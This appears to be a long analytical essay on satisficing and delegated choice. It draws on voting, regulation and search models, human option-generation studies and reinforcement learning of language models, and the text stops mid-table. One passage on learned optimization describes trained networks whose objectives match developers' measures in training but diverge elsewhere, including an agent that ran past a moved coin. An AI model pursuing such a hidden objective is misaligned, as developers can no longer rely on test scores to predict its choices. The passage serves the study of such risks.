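Elaborate plans also take a lot of work to devise and are easy to get wrong. Taking control of a supply chain might need 20 separate steps, including loans, negotiations and legal approvals. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruins it, the plan works only 82 per cent of the time, below the 0.90 threshold. The value of 0.999 in the chair example assumes that the buyer can repair failures along the way. Checking 20 steps at 0.5 each also comes to 10, far above the 3.3 at which the ordinary plan moved ahead. Mild plans have this advantage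 only because the drastic plan here is long.

Greater capability would change only some of these forces. If every examination took a tenth of the effort, the order by p/c would stay the same, because all the ratios would rise together. Under that rule, a drastic plan moves forward only if the effort of checking elaborate plans falls faster than that of checking simple ones, or if elaborate plans' chances of passing rise faster. Under Weitzman's rule, the same reduction in effort for every examination can be enough to bring the ambitious plans to the front. The effect of greater capability therefore depends largely on whether developers built the generator to find something acceptable with little effort or to find the highest reward.

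## What happens when the generator has preferences of its own?

Suppose the chair buyer hires a broker to find plans and tells him any plan with at least a 0.90 chance of success will do. The broker knows all five plans and earns a commission on whatever the buyer spends. He proposes controlling the supply chain because it costs the most, and the buyer accepts. Earlier generators favoured drastic plans because of how they searched or what their designers rewarded, but the broker favours this one because it pays him best.

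Let g(x) be the proposer's own payoff from option x. If he knows the value function u, the threshold and the available options, he can work out the set A of acceptable options and propose the one with the highest g. That option passes the test, so the outcome maximizes g within A. This is the best-first claim with g in place of u.

The proposer's preferences can be harmless. A broker on a flat fee who wants to go home early will phone one supplier, which is also the mildest acceptable plan. But the buyer can't count on a mild plan if she raises her threshold. At 0.95 the same broker has to arrange three suppliers, and at 0.97 he has to arrange the purchase of a supplier.

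When the proposer knows every option, raising the threshold never lowers the value of the plan the buyer gets, as long as some plan still passes. If the old proposal still passes, the proposer has no reason to change it. If it fails, the proposer must replace it with a plan that meets the higher threshold and is therefore worth more to the buyer. The buyer's chance of delivery thus stays the same or rises, but the effects on the furniture trade depend on what the broker likes.

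### The setter who wants the largest budget

Political scientists have a standard model of this situation. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to a vote and whom they call the setter. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The setter knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that a majority will approve.

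For example, suppose the voters' ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20, and voters dislike overspending as much as underspending. The fallback is 30 away from their ideal, so they accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 away. The setter proposes 80 and wins, because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The voters end up no better off than with the fallback.

| Fallback | Largest budget that passes | Distance from the voters' ideal |
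|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | no increase passes, so spending stays at 50 | 0 |

A worse fallback gives the setter more. Romer and Rosenthal prove this for voters with different ideal budgets, as long as each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. If the fallback is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes.

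Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the result with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if replacement is worthwhile, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the quality of the old one. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, the approved spending exceeds what any of the three voters in the example wants. Romer and Rosenthal draw a similar lesson about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their programmes from scratch every five years. They warned that if legislators could not let a programme's budget fall to zero, the threat of zero funding might strengthen the agency.

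School budgets in Oregon offered a way to test the model. Each district could raise a certain amount without a vote, roughly its 1916 spending increased by 6 per cent a year. A district with a base of $10,000 in 1916 could therefore raise about $370,000 in 1978 without a vote, while many districts had a base of zero and needed voters to approve everything they raised. The setter model predicts that, other things equal, districts with a large 1916 base will spend less today than districts with a small one. If competition between proposals gave voters what they wanted, the old base would make no difference. The paper reports no result because Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when it appeared. Their next article, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), dealt with uncertain turnout and repeated elections.

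The voters in this model are satisficers with a very low threshold, since they accept anything at least as good as the fallback. They would do better with a higher one. If they could commit to rejecting any budget more than 5 away from their ideal, the setter would propose 55. But once a budget of 79 is on the ballot, voting yes is better for them than getting the fallback of 20. A fixed threshold helps only if the chooser will turn down a proposal that is better than the fallback.

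### Why it can pay to forbid good projects

The setter knew exactly which budgets were possible, but in many organizations only the proposer knows what is available, so a chooser who sets a high threshold may get no proposal at all. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) analyses this trade-off. The chooser (the principal) announces in advance which kinds of project she will permit. The proposer (the agent) then picks his favourite permitted project from those he happens to have. She can check the project he picks but never learns what else he could have offered, and she can't pay him to choose differently.

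Their 2008 working paper of the same title begins with mergers. Suppose a firm could make either of two mergers. One would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The other would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 3, for a total gain of 8. If the regulator permits any merger with a positive total gain, the firm proposes the first. If the regulator permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the second, and total welfare is higher even though the regulator ignores profits. But if the first merger is the only one available, the stricter rule blocks a gain of 6.

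To find the best rule in general, let u be a project's value to the chooser and g its value to the proposer, and suppose for now that she doesn't care about g for its own sake. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule has the form

permit a project if u ≥ r(g),

where r(0) = 0 and r rises with g. The more the proposer likes a project, the more it has to do for the chooser. If he sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the rule forbids some projects that would benefit her.

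A chooser who permits every project worth more than zero to her can gain by forbidding those worth barely more than zero. She loses almost nothing if such a project is the only one available. If the proposer has another permitted project, he switches to it, and it is probably worth a good deal more to her. This gain is larger when she forbids projects the proposer likes a lot, because he would have chosen them over more of the alternatives. If he never has more than one project, forbidding a good one has no benefit, so she should permit every project worth more than zero to her.

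The working paper solves one case exactly. Projects arrive at random. Each is worth g to the proposer and u to the chooser, with g spread evenly between 0 and 1 and u spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of each other. If the average number of projects is m, the chooser's best rule is to accept a project only if u is at least r(g) = mg/(4 + mg). With an average of four projects, this threshold is g/(1 + g), so a project worth 0.4 to the chooser goes ahead if the proposer gets 0.5 from it but not if he gets 1.

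| Who chooses, and under what rule | Chance that a project goes ahead | Chooser's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, everything permitted | 98% | 0 |
| Proposer, any u above 0 permitted | 86% | 0.43 |
| Proposer, fixed threshold of 0.35 on u | 73% | 0.49 |
| Proposer, best rule r(g) | 75% | 0.50 |
| Chooser searches for herself | 86% | 0.57 |

Most of the benefit in this example comes from having a threshold at all. Raising it from 0 to 0.35 adds a little more, and making it depend on the proposer's payoff adds only about 0.01. With a fixed threshold, she also doesn't need to know what he gets out of each project.

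The best rule changes if the chooser also cares about the proposer's payoff. Suppose she gives it the same weight as her own, as a regulator maximizing total welfare does with profits. With an average of four projects, the best rule in this example is then to permit exactly those with u of at least 0, which is the consumer standard. The best rule also changes if the proposer has to work to find projects. Armstrong and Vickers find that the chooser may then want to permit some projects that are bad for her, because a proposer who expects too little from the search won't search hard enough.

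All of this requires the chooser to keep to her rule, but she will be tempted to relax it if the proposer reports that he has nothing she permits. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) models what happens if she can revise her rule in every round, using examples such as a university department that proposes candidates to the administration. If the proposer is patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that she permits everything from the start and he takes his favourite project. With two projects worth 0.6 and 0.9 to him, he is patient enough if he values a payoff one round later at more than two-thirds of the same payoff now. The projects in Li's model all benefit the chooser to some extent, so she ends up with the rule in the second row of the table. Simon's aspiration level would be open to the same problem, because it falls when satisfactory options are hard to find. First-found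 satisficing avoids the problem as long as its threshold stays fixed.

### A threshold that secures half of the best

Armstrong and Vickers look for the best rule given what the chooser knows about the proposer. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much the chooser can lose by delegating when she knows nothing about the proposer's preferences. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) calls this loss the delegation gap.

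In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, the proposer makes n independent draws from the same distribution of options, sees them all, and proposes one. The chooser sees only that one. Let M be the value to her of the best of the n draws, which she would get if she could see them all herself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold on u, the proposed option's value to her, guarantees her an expected value of at least half of E[M], whatever the proposer wants.

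The guarantee assumes that no option has a negative value to her and that rejecting a proposal gives both sides zero. It also assumes that the proposer never prefers getting nothing to having an acceptable option approved, and that he makes all n draws, with nothing deducted from payoffs for making them. She must be able to verify the value of his proposal, and she must know n and the distribution of her own values well enough to set the threshold. She must also commit to that threshold in advance.

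The proof relies on a prophet inequality, a result that compares a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees n random values one at a time and has to take or refuse each before seeing the next, while the prophet sees them all in advance and takes the largest. The inequality guarantees that the gambler can expect at least some fixed fraction of what the prophet gets. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first value above a suitable fixed threshold can expect at least half.

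The proposer ranks his n finds from most to least liked and proposes the first one that passes the chooser's test. The chooser gets the same result as a gambler who sees the finds in that order and takes the first to reach the threshold. Delegating to a self-interested proposer is therefore first-found satisficing, with his preferences as the proposal order. Samuel-Cahn's guarantee still applies because its proof works for any order.

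The proof is short. Let u1, ..., un be the values of the finds to the chooser, and set the threshold θ at the median of M, so that M reaches θ half the time. Write (z)+ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The best find can't exceed θ by more than all the excesses added together, so

E[M] ≤ θ + E[(u1 − θ)+] + ... + E[(un − θ)+].

Next, consider what the chooser gets. Half the time at least one find passes, and she receives at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her expected value. She also receives any excess over θ. Take find number i. With a probability of at least one half, none of the other finds passes. If find i passes in that case, the proposer has nothing else acceptable to offer, so she gets its whole excess whatever he prefers. The draws are independent, so this contributes at least half of E[(ui − θ)+]. Only one find can be the sole one that passes, so we can add these contributions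 without counting anything twice:

chooser's expected value ≥ ½(θ + E[(u1 − θ)+] + ... + E[(un − θ)+]) ≥ ½E[M].

If the distribution has point masses, M may equal θ with positive probability. The chooser must then have a rule for either accepting or rejecting options worth exactly θ, and at least one of these two rules preserves the guarantee.

No rule can guarantee the chooser, in general, more than half of what she would expect if she could see every option. Suppose a search nearly always turns up options worth 1 to her, and has a 1 per cent chance of also turning up one worth 100. The proposer prefers the options worth 1. If she could see everything, she would expect about 2. If she permits both kinds, he proposes an option worth 1. If she permits only the rare kind, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove the limit with an example of this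 type.

The chooser can secure more if the two sides' payoffs are independent of each other and continuously distributed. A threshold then secures her 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of E[M]. If she can also observe the proposer's payoff, she can secure about 74.5 per cent when n is large by setting a higher bar for options he likes more, as in Armstrong and Vickers's rule.

These fractions hold even for the worst possible distributions, and a chooser who knows her distribution can often do better. Suppose there are ten draws with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that E[M] is 0.909. With a threshold of 0.80, at least one draw passes 89 per cent of the time. Even if the proposer always offered the worst acceptable find, the chooser would get at least 0.80 × 0.89 on average, or about 0.71, which is 78 per cent of E[M].

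Kleinberg and Kleinberg also treat a case with search costs, building on Weitzman's boxes. Both sides know what each option would be worth, u to the chooser and g to the proposer, but the proposer must incur a cost c to learn whether an option is feasible, which has probability p. The chooser would examine options in descending order of u − c/p, their reservation prices. The proposer is searching for himself, so he examines them in descending order of g − c/p. The chooser can still secure half of the best expected value after search costs, but she has to set her threshold on u − c/p instead of u. An option she values highly can therefore fall below the threshold because it costs too much to investigate.

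### A minimum for what the test measures

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee on u holds whatever the proposer's preferences are, so a chooser who cares only about u has limited reason to fear a proposer with its own preferences. But the proof doesn't cover the options' other effects, and a threshold that guarantees a minimum u does not limit them.

Suppose the proposer has found k acceptable options, each doing an amount of harm to third parties that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to u, and that his payoff rises with the harm, as the broker's commission did. He proposes the most harmful of the k options, which does k/(k + 1) units of harm on average. That is 0.5 for one acceptable option, 0.9 for nine, and 0.99 for 99. A generator that picked at random from the acceptable options would average 0.5 in every case. So a more thorough search by a self-interested proposer can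 raise both the chooser's minimum and the harm to third parties.

The bound on the harm a random generator can do therefore doesn't apply to a generator with its own preferences. The ordinary chair buyer did 2 units of harm on average, but a broker who chooses among the same five plans based on his commission does 100 every time.

The chooser can add a second requirement, such as a limit on the harm. This works for any harm she can measure, although a proposer who gains from harm will go right up to the limit, as the setter went up to 80. It doesn't limit effects that neither requirement covers. The models of Romer and Rosenthal and of Armstrong and Vickers don't raise this problem in the same way, because in both the chooser's payoff includes everything she cares about. In those models, she loses part of the value she could have had.

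### Optimizers that arise in training

In these models, the proposer is a person or organization that had interests before anyone asked for a proposal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how an AI system might come to have something similar. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, and the resulting network could itself search over possible actions and rank them by its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective might agree with the developers' measure in training but differ from it elsewhere. Good scores would then guarantee good performance on the training tasks, much as a threshold guarantees a minimum of u, but they would not determine which of several equally scoring actions the network would choose.

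The argument was theoretical when it appeared, but researchers have since found evidence for parts of it in small or specialized systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned an aim that matched the intended one only in training, but this does not show that it searched over plans internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a trained chess network, which represented good moves several steps ahead and used them to choose its next move. That network's aim, winning at chess, was the one its developers intended.

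## What comes to people's minds first, and how good is it?

Simon could not say which of several winning moves a chess player would find first, because nobody had a theory of the order in which people examine their options. Economists and psychologists have since studied that order, either by watching people search a list or by giving them a problem and asking which options came to mind. People searching a list select mostly by testing each option against a threshold for what is good enough, but when they have to think of the options themselves, much of the selection happens in memory before they test any.

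### Searching a list of sums

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested Simon's rule in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). They wrote amounts of money as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", so that subjects would find the options hard to rank but researchers could rank them at once. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven additions and subtractions. Twenty-two students at New York University made 657 choices with no time limit, and each received the value of two of their choices, picked at random.

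The students missed the most valuable sum in 38 per cent of rounds and gave up $3.12 a round on average. The researchers couldn't tell from the final choices whether students had stopped early or miscalculated. So in a second experiment, with 76 students, the computer recorded each student's current selection at a random moment within two minutes, and the student learned only afterwards when that moment was. Students did best if they always selected the most valuable sum they had found so far, so the researchers could watch their choices change as they searched.

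The failure rates in the table come from the first experiment and the last two columns from the second.

| Sums on the menu | Operations per sum | Missed the best sum | Switches that went to a better sum | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 97% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 94% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 95% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 84% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 82% | $9.95 |
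| 40 | 7 | 65% | 86% | $10.84 |

A satisficer that works out one sum at a time should switch only to a better sum, and most switches did this. It should also stop once it holds a sum above its threshold. Caplin and his colleagues used data from the 68 students whose switches fitted one-at-a-time search to estimate a threshold for each kind of menu, allowing for some random variation. The thresholds match 78 to 90 per cent of these students' decisions to stop or go on, compared with 50 per cent if the students had decided at random.

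Dean's search-cost model predicts a lower threshold for harder sums and the same threshold for menus of any size. The threshold was lower for harder sums, as predicted, but for short sums it rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40, which Dean marks in his slides as not predicted by theory. The students may have searched too much in large menus. They may also have brought a habit from everyday life, where looking through more of a large range helps a shopper learn what is available, though in the laboratory they already knew how the values were distributed.

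The researchers found no sign that students in the second experiment lowered their threshold as they searched, although this would have been the best policy because further searching became less likely to affect the payment. A falling threshold conflicted with 32 per cent of the comparisons that could test it, while a fixed threshold conflicted with only 24 per cent of the comparisons that could test that rule. The researchers suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb, as Simon had proposed, instead of tuning their search to each situation. This supports the fixed threshold of first-found satisficing, although people apparently set a new one for each kind of menu.

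Stopping early explains the students' failures better than the idea that they read every sum but made mistakes in arithmetic. For such mistakes to explain the choices from 40 long sums, the typical error would have to be about $7, when the average sum was worth only about $4. Even then, the arithmetic-error model predicts that students would miss the best sum 44 per cent of the time, but in the second experiment they missed it 81 per cent of the time. It also predicts many more switches to worse sums than the students made.

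We estimate that the students' thresholds supplied between 2.3 and 5.6 bits of selection. Given the distribution the researchers drew the values from, about one sum in five reaches the lowest threshold in the table, $6.36, and one in 49 reaches the highest, $15.54. The students could hardly have put the valuable sums first, because the researchers had made sure that neither the first number nor the largest number in a sum was correlated with its total.

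### How the layout becomes the proposal order

The order still affected what the students found. In the second experiment, about 53 per cent searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, so whoever laid out the screen had set their proposal order. These students found the best sum less often when it was lower down.

In a third experiment, 21 students received menus of 20 sums, each with one to nine operations. The researchers told them that neither a sum's length nor its position was related to its value. The students again tended to work down the menu, but they also tended to take short sums before long ones. The p/c rule also puts short sums first when every option has the same chance of passing.

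Eye-tracking gives similar results for choices under time pressure. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, found that people choose well among the items they have looked at, but where they look first is unrelated to how much they value the items. People also look more often at certain parts of the display, which biases their choices towards the items there. The rule people used to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing, so this study supports Simon's rule less clearly than the experiment with sums does.

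### What experts think of first

Chess players have to think of candidate moves themselves. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied players in the 1940s, found that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but turned to the promising ones much sooner. He judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Later researchers attributed this to years of practice, which let a player recognize a familiar pattern and recall what to do about it.

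This partly supplies the theory that Simon was missing. It suggests that a strong player thinks of moves roughly in order of quality, at least in familiar positions. Such a player can stop at the first satisfactory move and still play nearly as well as someone who compared them all, because practice has trained the player to think of better moves first. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) studied move generation as a subject in its own right.

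Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab named the idea in *Take The First* (2003), which models how people generate options and choose among them. Under the take-the-first heuristic, experienced people in a familiar situation think of only two or three options, starting with those that fit the situation best, and usually choose the first. If they accept the first option whatever it is, they are satisficers whose threshold rejects nothing, so the generator alone determines their choice.

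Most of the tests come from sport, where researchers show players an attacking situation and ask what to do next. *When to blink and when to think* reports that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition to deliberation made faster and better choices. That fits the heuristic, but the experts were also more intuitive than the less skilled players, so skill could explain some of the difference, and a novice might not improve by deliberating less. In *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, Raab and Johnson (2007) followed handball players of various skill levels for two years, using eye-tracking to study how expertise affects search.

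The quality of a first idea also depends on the problem. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, asked chess players in three skill groups for a quick move, then for other candidates, and then for their best choice. Some positions called for long-term strategy and others for short-term tactics. The less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions.

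Expertise of this kind brings strong options to mind first, and in chess those options need not be mild. A player who instantly sees a crushing attack has a proposal generator that favours high-value moves, as the designer of a maximizer would want. The attack is harmless only because it affects nothing outside the game.

### What used to be good

Outside games, people need options for problems they have never met. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people use two kinds of value to generate these options and choose between them. One is how good an option has been on average in the past, which the mind stores and can look up with little effort. The other is how good the option would be now, which takes thought to work out. They suggest that the stored average determines which options come to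 mind, and the present value determines which of those people choose.

Their simulation shows why this division of labour is useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up past averages takes no time, working out one action's present value takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that works out every present value has time to act only once. If past and present values are imperfectly correlated, the agent gets the most value by working out the present values of only the 2 to 12 actions with the best past averages. Narrowing 1,000 actions to that many takes between 6.4 and 9 bits of selection, and choosing one of them takes another 1 to 3.6 bits. These agents therefore do most of their selecting before they work out any present values.

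To find out whether people do the same, Morris and colleagues ran nine online studies in the United States, with 3,972 participants after exclusions. In the first, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

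| Rating | Dishes that came to mind | Dishes chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Above average for the situation | 49% | 85% |
| Below average for the situation | 33% | 3% |

By contrast, 66 per cent of the dishes that came to mind were above average in general liking, and only 13 per cent were below. General liking predicted which dishes came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did, but it did not help to predict people's final choices. In a third study, another 105 people reported how often they ate each dish. Frequency had some effect on which dishes came to mind, but liking had nearly three times as much, so people were not just listing what they usually ate.

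The researchers could not know which dishes people had failed to think of, so they had to estimate how likely each dish was to come to mind. They avoided this problem in other studies by using the twelve months of the year as options. Participants learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The instructions made clear that the points were useless for this task, but high-scoring months still came to mind more often. In the first of these studies, with 324 participants, the odds of thinking of a month were about 40 per cent higher for the most valuable month than for the least valuable. This modest effect appeared again in a preregistered repeat. In a later study with 1,787 participants, it appeared when months earned points, but there was no clear effect when months lost points.

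Changing the goal did not easily change the proposals. When Morris and colleagues asked people to name the dinner they would least want, they kept thinking of dishes they liked. People looking for the worst dinner were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for the best were to think of one they disliked. This may simply be because people like more dishes than they dislike. A version that used months instead of dinners avoids this problem, but the researchers call its results preliminary.

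These studies show which options came to mind but not their exact order, and they rely on what participants remembered a moment later. Participants typically reported two to four options and could compare them, whereas a first-found satisficer never compares options. Morris and colleagues expect that people outside the laboratory usually alternate between thinking of options and judging them until one is good enough, with past value guiding which options come to mind throughout.

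A mind that relies on past value could favour options that gain power, like the earlier generator that counted a plan's successes without regard to the current task. Past value explains why people think of good options, but not why they so rarely think of ruthless ones.

### Options that seem impossible

*The psychological representation of modality* (2018), by Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe, describes a woman whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. She could hail a taxi, call a friend, steal a car, persuade the airport to delay the flight, or levitate. Phillips and Knobe claim that people don't picture most of these possibilities at all, and that they tend to leave out whatever is physically impossible, morally bad or very unlikely.

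Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested part of this claim in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* describes the method. Participants read short stories about people with problems, such as the broken-down car, and judged whether various actions were possible. The 144 actions were ordinary, physically impossible, immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (selling one's car for a ride to the airport). Half the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit.

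Time pressure made no real difference to judgements about ordinary actions. But according to Big Think, people in a hurry judged immoral actions to be impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while people who had time to reflect usually judged them to be possible. Phillips and Cushman conclude that people by default treat immoral and irrational actions as impossible. Even in a hurry, though, people accepted more than half of the immoral actions as possible. The participants were also judging actions that the researchers supplied, which is slightly different from generating options. Someone who calls hijacking possible when asked may never think of it unprompted.

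Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and argue that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They think this bias exists mainly to help with decisions. As TheScienceBreaker explains it, immoral and irrational actions are poor solutions to most problems, so someone who ignores them saves effort and seldom misses anything useful. Flores-Kanter (2020), in a commentary also titled *How We Know What Not To Think*, objects that the theory leaves out the effect of feelings on what comes to mind.

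If the theory is right, people overlook theft for much the same reason that they overlook a bad restaurant. Theft usually works out badly for them, partly because other people punish it. A person who had often got away with theft might think of it sooner. The bias may also do little to stop people from thinking of drastic plans that are legal. An ordinary buyer probably overlooks the option of buying a supplier because it is so unusual, but the head of a company that has bought five suppliers might think of it first.

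### Are people mild because of what they think of?

Armstrong noted that many people picture satisficers as mild. The experiments suggest this may be because experience and social norms shape which plans people consider in the first place. A person who orders chairs and stops at "good enough" is choosing from a short list already shaped in this way. A machine given the same 90 per cent threshold does not get that experience or those norms from the threshold.

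That inference goes beyond the evidence, which comes from studies of dinners, months, sums and ball games. People may choose mild plans for other reasons, and those reasons predict different responses when someone else proposes a drastic plan first.

| Why people choose mild plans | Response to a drastic plan proposed first | When the restraint would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic plans rarely come to mind | accept it | when another generator supplies the plans |
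| Drastic plans take too much effort | refuse it | when someone else does the work |
| Drastic plans are beyond their power | refuse it, because it would not succeed | when they gain enough power |
| Their standards cover more than the task | refuse it, even if it is easy and certain to work | when the written test leaves those standards out |

Effort affects how people search. The students took short sums first and settled for less when the sums were long. An ordinary buyer would need months of negotiation to take over a supply chain, so effort alone might keep that plan off the list. Limited power has much the same effect, because a plan that the buyer can't carry out would fail an honest test and have little past success to bring it to mind. Both explanations overlap with the first, because effort and power also help determine what people learn to propose.

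The last explanation is the most serious rival because, if it is right, good choices come from the test instead of the generator. The dental study shows that people's tests can be strict. A third of the dishes that came to mind were below average for the situation, but only 3 per cent of the chosen ones were. A buyer who thought of stealing the chairs would probably reject it for the same reason Thorstad would not rob a bank. People seldom state such standards when they say what would be good enough, because they expect the listener to share them.

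An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a task and a stated threshold. Some participants would think up their own plans, and others would first see a drastic plan that was cheap, feasible and certain to meet the threshold. If the generator explains most of the mildness of people's plans, many in the second group should accept a plan that hardly anyone in the first group proposed. If people's standards explain it, most of the second group should refuse the plan and ask for another.

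The generator explanation also predicts that people will become less mild as a search goes on. Morris and colleagues found in a pilot study that people consider more options when they have more time, and Phillips and Cushman found that reflection makes immoral actions seem possible. A buyer whose first three ideas have failed might therefore consider plans that would not have occurred to her at first. But she won't necessarily accept them, because reflection may also give her time to see what is wrong with them.

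*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* suggests another limit to habit, based on a recent learning model tested in simulations. The agent scores each action by subtracting the aspiration level from the action's average result, then multiplying by the action's share of past trials. This favours familiar actions that have worked, as long as some action meets the aspiration level. When none does, the most familiar actions score lowest, other things equal, so the agent turns to whatever it has tried least. If people behave similarly, the habits that keep a buyer with one supplier will protect the furniture trade only while one supplier is good enough.

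## What do trained AI systems propose first?

Chess players learn through practice which moves to consider first, and AI systems learn something similar through training. The system proposes answers or actions, a test accepts some of them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely to be proposed next time. The proposal generator then does selection that the test used to do, so later runs need fewer tests.

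### One training step

Suppose a chair buyer with a threshold of 0.90 knows only three plans. The local shops fail the test, while the single supplier and control of the supply chain pass. The generator gives each plan a score s and proposes it with a probability proportional to e^s. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, one step changes each plan's score on average by

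p × (reward − average reward),

where p is the probability of proposing that plan. At the start, half of all proposals pass, so the average reward is 0.5. The score of the local shops changes by 0.50 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.25. The single supplier gains 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.20, and control of the supply chain gains 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05.

| | Before training | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
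| Proposes local shops | 50% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Proposes one supplier | 40% | 49.7% | 85.9% |
| Proposes control of the supply chain | 10% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Average number of tests per purchase | 2 | 1.66 | 1.07 |

Unlike the acceptance test, this kind of training changes the odds between acceptable plans. They start at 4 to 1 in favour of the single supplier and reach 11.6 to 1 after ten steps. Control of the supply chain passes the test every time, yet the generator ends up proposing it less often than at the start. The generator proposed the single supplier four times as often at first, so that plan received four times as much reinforcement. If the two plans had swapped starting probabilities, the generator would have ended up proposing control of the supply chain 86 per cent of the time.

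Some other methods would keep the odds at 4 to 1. One is to train the generator to copy accepted proposals, because it then learns the distribution the satisficer was already choosing from. Another is to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the original generator, provided training finds the exact optimum. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives the formula for that optimum, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor before rescaling. Real training works from small samples and usually falls short of the optimum.

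### From AlphaZero to language models

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its successor AlphaZero learned board games using a neural network that gave each legal move a probability. A search then explored what might follow, focusing mostly on moves that the network rated as likely or that had gone well so far. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, so in later games the network immediately gave high probabilities to moves that previously had to be found by searching. These programs were closer to maximizers than to satisficers, because the search compared moves and the network learned to rank the strongest first.

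Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the tendencies of the resulting base model shape what it later proposes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's final answer to a maths problem is right or whether its code passes a set of tests. This check is an acceptance test with a fixed threshold, and training makes answers that pass more likely.

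Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and problems that include pictures. For maths they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They measured how often a model's first answer was right, which reflects what the generator proposes first. They also measured how many problems it solved at least once in up to 1,024 attempts, which reflects what it proposes at all within a realistic number of tries.

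The table follows the 7-billion-parameter model through training, using 821 competition problems that it did not train on.

| Training steps | Right at the first attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

If the success rate on a single problem rises from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, the average number of attempts needed to find a correct answer falls from 9.8 to 3.5. This shifts about 1.5 bits of selection from the test to the generator. First-attempt success rose much more on the training problems, from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, so part of the gain did not carry over to new problems.

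The base model overtook the trained one on other benchmarks too. With 32 billion parameters and 128 attempts, it solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in the Minerva set. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. Guessing explains little of this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems that it solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

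Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a language model find solutions faster but does not teach it new ones. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero could keep discovering strategies because Go has far fewer possible actions than language does. A language model needs its pretraining to produce anything sensible, but pretraining also keeps it close to the answers it already tends to give. In their experiments, a model did learn new solutions when trained on answers written by a stronger model.

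### How training loses solutions

Training can also make a correct solution disappear from the proposals. In many training methods, the model answers each problem several times, and the update depends on how each answer compares with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhou calculates how often this happens with groups of eight answers.

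| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all eight are wrong |
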